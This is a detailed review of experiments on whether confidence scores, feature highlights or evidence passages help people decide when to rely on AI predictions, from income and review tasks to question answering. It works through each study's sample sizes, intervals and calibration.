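Zhang and colleagues' first experiment deserves more weight than their second. It had 72 participants and showed that a confidence score presented as a frequency affects when people switch to the AI's prediction. The second experiment, which compared scores with explanations, had only 27 participants, nine in each group.

The small groups matter most for the accuracy comparison. With nine people per group, a true difference would have to be about ten points to have a four-in-five chance of being detected, which is as large as the gap between people alone and the AI. The p-value of .457 therefore doesn't show that the displays were equally good, because such a result would be likely even if the score or the bars improved accuracy by several points.

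The switching result is stronger, though less strong than p < .001 suggests. That figure comes from comparing pairs of arms afterwards, while the overall test across the three arms gave p = .028, which is the safer figure to use. Each point on the curves also rests on few decisions, because people can switch only when they disagree with the AI. Under the assumptions in the first table, nine people would produce about 36 disagreements in the lowest confidence band and about 18 in the highest, few enough that one participant who never switches can change the shape of a curve.

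Zhang and colleagues assigned people at random within the first experiment but recruited the explanation arm afterwards, so its members might have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the chart. There is no particular sign that they did, but with nine people, a couple of unusually stubborn participants would be enough to lower the arm's switching rate.

Another experiment from the same year makes the null result for explanations easier to believe. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* reported a larger study, with about 300 people, in which AI predictions helped but adding explanations to them did not. The experiment had no arm with confidence scores, so it supports only Zhang and colleagues' comparison of explanations with the bare prediction.

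Both studies leave open whether users with specialist knowledge would have done better. Unlike the doctor in the LIME paper's flu example, lay people judging incomes from 1994 had little knowledge to check the bars against. A payroll specialist might have noticed that the model was giving too much weight to marriage in a low-paid trade. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of salaries, so their results don't settle the question either.

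The experiment also tested only one chart. Drawing in the total of the SHAP values, marking the distance to the decision boundary, or showing only the three most important attributes might have produced a different curve. The finding is about how people read this display. The 2025 paper *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* goes further than this finding when it summarises Zhang and colleagues as showing that local explanations have no noticeable effect on trust calibration.

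Zhang and colleagues showed the confidence score only as a frequency, never as a percentage, and this wording may have helped it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared the two formats with lay people who were judging photographs of skin lesions for cancer. One group saw the prediction without confidence information, and the other three also saw the model's confidence as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Calibrating the percentage brought no significant benefit, but the frequency seems to have helped people adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to stick to their first answer.

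However, a difference between raw and calibrated percentages would have been hard to detect. Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.06, measured on only 50 images, so the two groups saw fairly similar numbers. The difference between formats matters more for the income experiment, because it suggests that part of the effect Zhang and colleagues attributed to confidence may come from how they phrased it, and a designer who replaces their sentence with "70%" can't count on the same curve.

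However, in a study of people answering questions with AI help, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that confidence was not a strong predictor of whether they switched, and that its effect varied substantially with the quality of the explanation. Income profiles come with no written argument for people to judge, which may be why nothing competed with the score's influence.

Zhang and colleagues had no arm that showed both the score and the bars. Their results favour the score if an interface has room for only one display, but most interfaces have room for two. If people had the score and didn't need to add up the bars themselves, they might use the bars for things the score can't show, such as whether a prediction relies on a bad reason. Or long bars might reassure them about predictions with low confidence scores.

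## 2021: explanations added to a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an explanation adds anything to a confidence score, using 1,626 crowd workers and three tasks. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its prediction and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. Adding the explanation never raised accuracy significantly.

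### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues started from a problem with the earlier studies. In all seven experiments they tabulated, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In the income task, for example, people working with the AI were right 73% of the time and the AI alone 75%. Anaesthetists predicting low blood oxygen during surgery scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the AI alone scored 0.81. Explanations may well have helped people in such studies, but an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI alone.

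The new experiments therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as its users. In two of the tasks, one with beer reviews and one with Amazon book reviews, users decided whether a review was positive or negative. The third used practice questions for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a US entrance exam. These questions test logical reasoning and have four possible answers.

Bansal and colleagues measured how well people did alone in a pilot and then picked the test items so that the AI would do about as well:

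| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone (pilot) | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| AI's errors | 8 | 8 | 7 |

They also removed ambiguous reviews, so every item had a clear right answer. This makes accuracy easy to score, but it means the AI's errors were all on reviews that a careful reader could get right. In ordinary use, many of an AI's errors would be on reviews that are hard for everyone.

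Each arm had about 100 participants, and each person took part in only one. After each item, participants learned whether they had answered correctly, so they could find out during the session how good the AI was. Before the main task they had to pass a short test, which 84% passed for the reviews and only 35% for the LSAT questions. The LSAT results therefore come from people who were already fairly good at such questions.

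### The confidence baseline and the bonuses

Bansal and colleagues used predictions shown with a confidence score as their baseline because it was harder to beat than predictions alone. Most models can easily produce a score, and earlier research had found that information about uncertainty improves decisions.

The scores for the reviews came from RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had trained further on each kind of review. Its raw scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers used separate data to correct them. The corrected scores separated good predictions from bad ones. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 (72%) of the other 25.

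This gave people a better use for the score than they had in the income task, where the AI was probably more accurate than they were at every confidence level. People who judged the beer reviews alone in the main experiment were right 82% of the time. If they were equally accurate on the low-confidence half, following the AI on the 25 confident predictions and trusting themselves on the rest would have given them 24 + 20.5 correct answers out of 50, or 89%. The group with the score also achieved 89%. The match may be a coincidence, since people may have found the low-confidence reviews harder than the others, but the calculation shows that a score alone could make a team much more accurate than either the person or the AI.

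For the LSAT questions, the confidence score was a less direct measure of the chance that the AI was right, because the interface rescaled the model's probabilities so that its top two answers added up to 100%. If the model gave 40% to its first choice and 20% to each of the others, the interface would have displayed 67%. A user who took this for the chance that the answer was right would have trusted the AI too much.

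The pay discouraged people from simply copying the AI. For the reviews, each correct answer earned five cents, with a bonus of 50 cents for more than 90% correct or a dollar for more than 95%. Someone who always followed the AI would get 42 reviews right and earn $2.10 with no bonus, while someone who got 48 right would earn $3.40. The LSAT bonuses discouraged copying less, because two of the three thresholds (30% and 50%) were below the AI's accuracy and only the third (85%) was above it.

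### What the explanations contained

In a pilot with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues had tried two ways of highlighting words. One highlighted only the words that supported the AI's prediction. The other also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer, in a different colour. The first helped people slightly when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The second did less harm when the AI was wrong, presumably because it made people more likely to consider the other answer.

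This led to the adaptive explanation, which changes with the AI's confidence. When the AI is confident, the interface highlights only the evidence for its answer. Otherwise, it also highlights the evidence against it. The threshold was the median confidence, about 89% for both kinds of review, so half the reviews got each treatment. In one case the AI wrongly called a book review positive, with 62.7% confidence. The interface highlighted the most positive sentence in the colour of the "positive" button and the most negative sentence in the other button's colour. A hurried reader who saw only the positive highlight might have accepted the prediction without reaching the criticism.

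For the reviews, most highlights came from LIME. People in the pilot had complained about highlights that made no sense, so the researchers added an arm in which an "expert", one of the paper's authors, picked a short convincing phrase for each side in the adaptive display. This arm was meant to show how well the display would work with the best possible explanations.

No automatic method produced usable explanations for the LSAT questions, so people wrote them all. A test-preparation book explained the correct answers, and one of the researchers shortened these explanations to at most two sentences. The book had no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researcher wrote them, matching the tone and length of the real ones. On the seven questions that the AI got wrong, participants who saw an explanation of its answer were reading a deliberately plausible argument for a wrong answer. To notice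 the error, they had to find the flaw in the argument, which may be as much work as answering the question. The explanations contained no information about how the model had reached its answer, since they were written without consulting it. They therefore tested whether a good argument helps people judge a recommendation, not whether insight into the model does.

### No gain over the score

People shown only the confidence score were more accurate than both the AI and unassisted people on all three tasks. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unassisted people. In relative terms, their accuracy was 2.2% higher than unassisted people's on book reviews and 20.1% higher on the LSAT questions. Every group shown an explanation also beat both the AI and unassisted people, which had not happened in any of the seven earlier experiments.

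But adding explanations to the score had no detectable effect on accuracy. On beer reviews, people with the score and one-sided highlights were right 88% of the time, one point less than people with the score alone (p = .24). The difference was not significant on book reviews (p = .22) or LSAT questions (p = .64) either. Highlighting both sides did no better than highlighting one, and neither did the adaptive explanation. Replacing LIME's highlights with the author's also made no significant difference.

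A later reanalysis makes it possible to estimate the size of these differences. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the 2021 review data with a different way of using an AI, in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. Because they compared every arm with this same procedure, subtracting one comparison from another gives the gap between an explanation arm and the confidence arm, in percentage points:

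| Explanation added to the score | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided highlights, LIME | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Two-sided highlights, LIME | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Adaptive, LIME | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Adaptive, human-chosen | +0.3 | +0.3 |

These figures are approximate because some rely on the midpoints of the intervals that Berger and colleagues report, but they agree in direction with the test statistics in the original paper. On book reviews, all four explanations did slightly better than the score alone, while on beer reviews three of the four did worse.

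The explanations failed on book reviews even though improvement was possible. Berger and colleagues found that asking a second person to settle disagreements beat the confidence arm by 2.2 points on that task, about twice the estimated gain from the best explanation. The second person was needed on only 22% of the reviews. On beer reviews, the same procedure beat the confidence arm by just 0.3 points, so there may have been less room for any method to improve on that task.

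### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall averages don't show these opposite effects because they combine both cases. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendation.

The AI's accuracy determines how these effects balance. On the reviews, it was right 42 times and wrong 8 times, so if explanations cut people's accuracy on its errors by ten points, a gain of 1.9 points on its correct predictions would offset the loss. On the LSAT questions, with 13 right and 7 wrong, the gain would have to be 5.4 points. A team with a very accurate AI can therefore keep the same overall accuracy while its members become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, even though catching mistakes is the main reason to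 include them.

The pattern reversed on book reviews. When the AI was wrong, one-sided highlights improved people's decisions by 5% compared with the score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's obvious mistakes on book reviews for themselves, so they stopped relying on it and the highlights no longer persuaded them. In the coded written answers, 30% of people in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% on the LSAT questions. One beer participant instead "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" after several mistakes. Marvin was the AI's name in the interface.

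That account is plausible, but it seems hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the AI's errors and people's errors were much more strongly correlated on book reviews than on the other tasks. If people could easily see the AI's mistakes, they should have made few of the same ones. Both statements might hold if the correlation came mostly from reviews that were easy for everyone, but the paper does not resolve this. The evidence is also limited because everyone in a task saw the same items. The harm on beer reviews was measured on only eight AI errors, and the benefit on book reviews on eight others, so different reviews might have changed either result.

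The adaptive explanation partly worked as its designers intended. People agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence reviews when they saw highlights for both sides, and they still mostly agreed with it on the confident ones. This barely changed their accuracy, possibly because of where the AI's errors fell. One of the 25 confident predictions was wrong, so even perfect judgement on those could have corrected only one review in fifty. Of the 25 low-confidence predictions, seven were wrong and 18 were right, so making people doubt all of them helps only if they can then work out which seven to reject. The two-sided highlights may have made people more doubtful without helping them do that.

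People also rarely used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the coded sample, 138 people mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 mentioned using it for checking, while 29 used the highlights to skim the review faster. The study measured accuracy and not speed, so it could have missed a benefit for people with thousands of reviews to read. Another 90 people mentioned the confidence score, and some stopped trusting the AI when the score fell below a cut-off, which averaged 83% on beer reviews and 89% on book reviews. People mentioned using the score about equally often whether or not they also had an explanation, so the highlights do not seem to have reduced its use.

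Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive, human-chosen highlights said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only the score. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. This matches Buçinca and colleagues' finding with the nutrition task that people's preferences are a poor guide to which display improves their decisions.

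### What the null result excludes

"No significant difference" can mean that an experiment was too small to detect a real difference, or that it was large enough to show that any difference is small. The 2021 study had about 100 people per group, while the income task's comparison of the score and the SHAP chart had nine, so the 2021 study was far more precise.

The beer results show how much. People with the score alone averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between individuals, and people with added one-sided highlights averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 6. For groups of 100, the standard error of the difference is

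$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{100} + \frac{0.06^2}{100}} \approx 0.0078,$$

or about 0.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference of −1 point. The gain from adding the highlights therefore lies between about −2.5 and +0.5 points. The published means are rounded, but the reported test statistic (−1.18) implies a difference of −0.9, so the rounding matters little. Using the actual group sizes, which were slightly below 100, widens the interval by about a tenth of a point on each side.

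Whether this is evidence of no gain depends on how large a gain would be worth having. If a designer would add the highlights only for at least one more correct decision per hundred, the beer result is evidence against a gain of that size, because the whole interval lies below one percentage point. The result doesn't exclude a gain of a third of a point, but few designers would clutter an interface for that.

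The beer result does not show that the two displays are equally good, however. To show that, the whole interval would have to fall within a narrow band around zero. Berger and colleagues use such a band in their own comparisons, treating differences of less than one point either way as too small to matter, but the beer interval reaches down to −2.5. If the estimate is treated as a bell curve centred on −1, the chance that the highlights raised accuracy by more than a point is less than 1%. The remaining probability is split about evenly between a negligible difference and a loss of more than a point.

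The other tasks give weaker evidence. For book reviews, the estimated gain of 1.1 points and the test statistic of 1.23 imply a standard error of about 0.9 points. Estimating the gain on the LSAT questions requires assuming a standard deviation. If it is 12 points, which is reasonable for a 20-question test, the test statistic of 0.427 implies a gain of about 0.7 points.

| Task | Estimated gain from one-sided explanations | Approximate 95% interval |
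|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | −1.0 | −2.5 to +0.5 |
| Book reviews | +1.1 | −0.7 to +2.9 |
| LSAT questions | +0.7 | −2.6 to +4.0 |

The paper correctly concludes that explanations gave no significant improvement on any of the three tasks. The stronger claim, that they gave no worthwhile improvement, has good support only for beer reviews, where the results rule out a gain of one extra correct decision per hundred. If the true effect is the same for both kinds of review, combining them gives a gain of about −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +1.0. That would make a gain of more than a point unlikely for this kind of task in general, but the two results differ enough to make the assumption doubtful.

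These intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from sampling people, with the 50 reviews and the AI's errors on them held fixed. The AI would make different errors on a new set of reviews, and the difference between beer and books suggests that this could change the result as much as the choice of participants.

### The missing arms

Bansal and colleagues had no arm with only the prediction and no arm with an explanation but no score. Their design therefore covers just one of the six pairs of arms in a full comparison, the score alone against the score with an explanation. It can't show whether people would have done as well with a bare prediction as with a prediction and a score, so the success of the confidence arm may be due more to the prediction than to the percentage. It also can't show whether explanations would help people whose AI gives no usable score.

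*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which also contains the visual-puzzle experiments, describes a later experiment on LSAT questions that includes some of the missing arms. It reuses the expert explanations from the 2021 study, and its predictions come from ChatGPT-5. One group sees only the prediction, while the others also see the expert's explanation, reasons written by ChatGPT-5, or ChatGPT-5's probability for each possible answer. Each person answers ten questions. The experiment can directly compare explanations with scores, but no group sees both, so it cannot repeat the comparison Bansal and colleagues made. Adding a group that sees both would put all four arms in a single LSAT experiment.

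### Later readings of the same data

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed the 2021 LSAT data and also found no significant improvement from any of the explanations. It then separated two sources of lost accuracy by comparing participants with two ideal decision-makers. The first sees the question, a person's independent answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The second follows the AI as often as the participants did, but chooses the best questions on which to do so. The accuracy gap between the two ideals is the loss from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second ideal and the participants is the loss from following it on the wrong questions.

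People in every arm followed the AI somewhat more than the ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. An interface that only made people more sceptical would have barely helped, because they would have rejected more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

The main analysis overstates the ideal performance because it treats the patterns in this data set as the true probabilities. The conclusions held up with a coarser, more cautious version of the ideal. The gap that remained also shows that there was plenty of room for improvement on the LSAT questions, so the explanations did not fail there merely because there was nothing left to gain.

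The same paper argues that an explanation carries no information beyond the question and the AI's answer, so it cannot change the choice of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can help real people only by making something easier to see. Feature explanations like those from LIME and SHAP make the model's decision rule easier to see. On the LSAT questions, people lacked knowledge of where that rule fails, which a description of the rule doesn't provide.

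Bansal and colleagues thought that the timing of the advice had also limited how well their explanations worked. People saw the prediction before they had formed an opinion, and on the reviews the highlights lay on top of the text, which made it almost impossible to read the review independently. The researchers suggested showing the AI's answer only after the person's own, or explaining it only when the two disagree. Either way, people would have to answer first and would lose the time that the highlights were saving them. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) similarly identified the main difficulty as getting experts to spend just enough time on a case to form an informed opinion before using the AI's guess, confidence and explanation. It suggested that adding more information to the guess was probably not the solution.

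*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reasoned is not enough. Fok had also co-written the 2021 study, and its results fit this view fairly well. Highlighted words in a beer review are evidence, but whether the review is positive also depends on the other words, so a person has to read the whole review to check the answer. An argument for an LSAT answer can be checked in principle, but only 2% of LSAT participants who used the explanations reported doing so, and Bansal and colleagues thought the effort of checking might be the reason. Fok argues that in most decision tasks, no explanation the interface could show would make the answer easy to verify. Question answering can be an exception, because the interface can show the passage from which the AI took its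 answer.

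## Question answering, 2020–2026: confidence against evidence users can check

Highlights in a beer review only mark text that the reader can already see, whereas a passage from Wikipedia can tell someone a fact they did not know. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, tested whether this kind of evidence adds anything to a confidence score. Open-domain question answering (QA) means answering short factual questions from a large collection of documents, as voice assistants and search engines do. The study appeared in 2021 as *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*

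### Accepting or rejecting an answer

González and colleagues used real Google searches from the Natural Questions dataset. For each question, the system found relevant Wikipedia passages of about 100 words and picked a few words from one of them as its answer. Participants could only accept or reject that answer. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting, so it made sense to accept any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. The researchers chose questions so that the system was right exactly half the time. Someone who accepted everything, rejected everything or tossed a coin would therefore decide correctly about half the time.

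The experiment tested five preregistered hypotheses about accuracy with 525 crowd workers, 75 in each of seven arms. Each worker judged 40 questions from a pool of 120, and their first four did not count.

One question was how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* had. People in the prediction-only arm heard the answer, "two". Those in the confidence arm also heard that the system was 41 percent confident. People in the other three spoken arms heard the answer, the same score, the title of the Wikipedia article and some evidence from it. The evidence in one arm was the sentence containing the answer, which reported that Netflix had cancelled the series after two seasons. In another it was the whole passage, and in the third it was a summary that the researchers had written by hand, as long as the sentence but with more of the passage's facts. Two more arms showed the sentence or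 the passage on a screen, again with the score.

| Display | Interface | Correct decisions | Median seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Spoken | 57.2% | 10.2 |
| Score | Spoken | 68.1% | 9.4 |
| Score and one sentence | Spoken | 75.6% | 24.3 |
| Score and summary | Spoken | 71.3% | 24.4 |
| Score and passage | Spoken | 70.4% | 44.9 |
| Score and one sentence | Screen | 74.7% | 10.4 |
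| Score and passage | Screen | 77.6% | 16.1 |

The score alone raised accuracy by almost eleven points over the bare answer, and the spoken sentence added another 7.5 points (p < .01). The spoken summary and passage also improved on the score, by 3.2 points (p = .4) and 2.3 points (p = .9), but these gains were not statistically significant and could easily be chance. The paper's introduction nevertheless claims that every spoken explanation outperformed calibrated confidence.

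The sentence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who heard only the score accepted 40% of the wrong answers, and those who also heard the sentence accepted 34%. Half the answers were right, so the overall accuracies imply that the two groups accepted about 76% and 85% of the right ones. The groups accepted nearly the same share of all answers, 58% and 60%. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, nearly all the gain from the heat map came from people accepting more answers. Accepting more answers at random could not have raised accuracy here, because the system was right only half the time.

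This result also depends less on a handful of errors, because the AI made 60 mistakes, compared with eight in the beer review experiment. The statistical analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others.

The same passage worked much better on screen than through a speaker. The spoken version lasted 30 to 40 seconds, and nearly 65% of listeners found it too long, while over 85% of readers thought the length was right. Unlike readers, listeners cannot skip to the relevant line.

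### What the gain over the score depends on

Every explanation condition also gave the confidence score, so the study compares a score alone with a score plus evidence, as Bansal and colleagues did with reviews and LSAT questions. It cannot show whether evidence alone would beat a score alone. The explanation conditions also named Wikipedia and the article, which the confidence condition did not. This probably does not explain why the single sentence succeeded, since the summary and the spoken passage also came with those names and did not clearly beat the score.

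Nobody in the study saw a written confidence score by itself. When González and colleagues say that evidence beat confidence in both interfaces, their on-screen result compares people who read the evidence with people who heard the score. The medium clearly mattered for the long passage, but it made little difference to the single sentence, which gave 75.6% when spoken and 74.7% when read. A score is even shorter, so it would probably have done about as well on the screen as it did when spoken, which makes the advantage of written evidence plausible.

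The researchers also removed questions beforehand if they were ambiguous, had faulty reference answers, or had an answer of the wrong type, such as a place when the question asked for a date. They dropped questions that the system had answered correctly from a passage that did not support the answer. For example, when asked who plays Oscar in *The Office*, the system named the right actor but cited a sentence saying only that he is a Cuban-American actor and comedian. A careful user might reject that answer because of the evidence, but a user who saw only the score would have no such reason to. Removing these cases therefore favours evidence in the comparison.

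By a rough calculation, about 18% of right answers would need to have evidence that did not support them before the accuracy of people who heard the sentence fell to the confidence arm's 68.1%. This assumes that these people would have rejected all such answers and that nothing else changed. González and colleagues describe the problem as infrequent, so the gain would probably shrink in ordinary use without disappearing.

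### How good the confidence score was

González and colleagues calibrated their confidence scores by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy. Calibrated scores are a stronger baseline than uncalibrated ones, but choosing questions so that half the model's answers are right can make the confidence scores miscalibrated.

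Suppose the model is normally right on 35% of questions. To raise that to 50%, researchers have to keep right answers about 1.86 times as often as wrong ones. Of 100 answers shown with 41% confidence, 41 would be right and 59 wrong in the original mix. In the new mix, there would be about 76 right answers for every 59 wrong ones, so 56% would be right. Users who trusted the 41% figure would reject answers they should accept. González and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. The same scores appeared in all the explanation arms, but people in the confidence arm had no other information to help them judge the answers.

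The 35% is a realistic figure from *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022), which used a similar model on the same dataset. Si, Min and colleagues argue that a calibrated score can still be useless. If a model is right on 35% of questions and shows 35% beside every answer, its scores match its accuracy perfectly, but they give users no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Temperature scaling can push scores closer together in this way. On one harder dataset, it left every prediction's score between 10% and 50%.

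Si and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure of error, which they call MacroCE:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i \in \text{right}} (1 - c_i) + \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} c_i\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence shown with answer $i$, and $n_r$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The first term measures how far the scores of right answers fall short of 100% on average, and the second measures the average score of wrong answers. Showing 35% for every answer gives (0.65 + 0.35)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Temperature scaling barely improved this measure, from 0.445 to 0.425. The paper's own method lowered it to 0.317. That method compares five versions of the model saved at different points in training, and gives an answer a score of 1 if enough of them agree with the final version and 0 otherwise.

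They then asked 20 people, five in each of four arms, to judge whether the model's answers to 100 questions were correct. They report precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because the model was right on 35 of the 100 questions, these figures give estimates of the other quantities:

| Score shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Correct judgements (estimate) |
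|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 57% | 50% |
| Raw | 67% | 59% | 50% |
| Temperature-scaled | 72% | 49% | 58% |
| Consistency (0 or 1) | 68% | 37% | 65% |

The raw score hardly helped, the calibrated score helped more, and the consistency score helped most. Someone who always followed the consistency score would have judged about 68% of the answers correctly, slightly more than the people who sometimes overruled it. With five people per arm, one unusually trusting or suspicious participant could change any of these figures. Because most answers were wrong, someone who rejected all of them would have been right 65% of the time, but would have had no answers to use.

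The estimated seven-point gap between the temperature-scaled and consistency scores is about as large as the gain from González and colleagues' evidence sentence. A better score might therefore have produced some of that gain. The score and the sentence could equally well be useful together, since users can sometimes tell from a sentence, but not from a score, that the system misread the question. Neither study tested a better score combined with an evidence sentence.

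### When everyone can already see the passage

González and colleagues suggest that their explanations worked because, unlike highlights on a review, they gave people knowledge they lacked. An experiment in *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) fits this idea. All participants saw the passage and the system's proposed answer, and only the highlighting differed.

A QED explanation breaks the link between question and passage into steps. For example, the question might be how many seats the University of Michigan stadium has, and the passage might contain the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601." The explanation first picks out that sentence, then links "Its" to the stadium named in the question. A person can then check the remaining claim, that the official capacity of something is the number of seats in it.

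Each of the 354 raters judged about 40 answers, from a set of 50 right and 50 wrong ones, as correct or incorrect. Researchers made the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasoned in this way.

| Highlighting | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers spotted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.4% | about 45% | 67.5% |
| Answer and its sentence | 92.4% | 47.1% | 69.7% |
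| Full QED explanation | 90.6% | 49.7% | 70.2% |

The full explanation raised overall accuracy by 2.7 points. It made a statistically significant difference to how often raters spotted wrong answers, while the effect of highlighting the sentence alone was less certain. González and colleagues found a larger gain, 7.5 points, from adding a sentence people had not seen, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having the evidence rather than from showing how it connects to the question. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different participants and questions.

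Lamm and colleagues did not show any raters confidence scores, and their choice of questions would have made a fair comparison impossible. The right answers were ones the model had not been confident enough to give, and the wrong answers were guesses it had given, so confidence scores would have tended to be higher for the wrong answers. This selection also made the test difficult. Raters marked over 70% of the system's answers as correct, even though they knew it was wrong about half the time.

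### Passages against a written verdict

Large language models made it easy to replace the passage with a fluent paragraph arguing for a verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. Chenglei Si also led the calibration paper, which is a separate study.

Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. The third saw the claim with a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those of 2026), which was based on the same paragraphs and included a verdict. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one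 arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was much faster, at about one minute per claim against two and a half. But the averages hide a large difference between the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and those it got wrong:

| Display | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
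|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than they would have by guessing. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found the same problem in another question-answering task, where helpful explanations could lower people's performance when the explanations supported a wrong prediction.

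People who saw the paragraphs along with ChatGPT's verdict spent about 2.7 minutes per claim. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, less often than people who saw the paragraphs without the verdict. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives people who saw both an overall accuracy of about 77%. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people did not beat it even with nearly 1,900 words of source text to read per claim.

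Each group had only 16 people, though, and they varied so much that the margin of error on a difference in overall accuracy between two groups is about seven points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a useful gain from combining the displays. No group saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether a score would have warned people of the wrong explanations. Even the comparison between paragraphs and explanations is uneven, because only the explanations came with the AI's verdict.

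Some participants caught errors from the explanation alone, and their comments show that in about 41% of these cases they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. A user could see that these details supported the claim. This kind of check works only when the model reaches the wrong verdict but states the facts correctly.

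### Expert teams with two AI teammates

The participants in *AI, Take the Wheel* had much more knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answers than crowd workers usually have. They were 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, who played 24 games at two tournaments, one in person and one online. Before each round or game, a team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems that other people had built in an open competition.

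In one phase of the game, an AI could buzz in and answer by itself unless its team had muted it. In another, a team that had won a question answered three follow-up questions. For each one, the players agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

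Teams saw every answer with its score and explanation, so the study did not compare displays. Its evidence on what influenced the players comes from their behaviour and from a researcher's notes on the reasons they gave in the recordings. The paper's appendix covers 682 cases in which a team revised its answer and had a real choice to make. Teams adopted an answer that both AIs shared in 55% of these cases and relied on their own knowledge in 34%. They decided based on the explanations in 30 cases and were right in 25 of them, and decided based on the confidence scores in 11 and were right in six.

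Eleven cases are too few to show how well confidence scores work. The scores also came from different systems, each with its own way of estimating confidence, so a higher number from one system did not mean a more reliable answer than a lower number from another. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When people and AIs disagreed, choosing by confidence did little better than chance. Confidence only weakly predicted switching, but because players could not compare the scores, this finding does not contradict the income experiment, where all the scores came from one calibrated model.

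Agreement between their AIs gave the players a better signal of uncertainty. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but when the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one AI was right. The consistency score similarly treats agreement between versions of one model as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement with one AI could also mislead a team. In 31 cases, a team's wrong answer matched one AI's while the other AI had the right answer, and the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of them.

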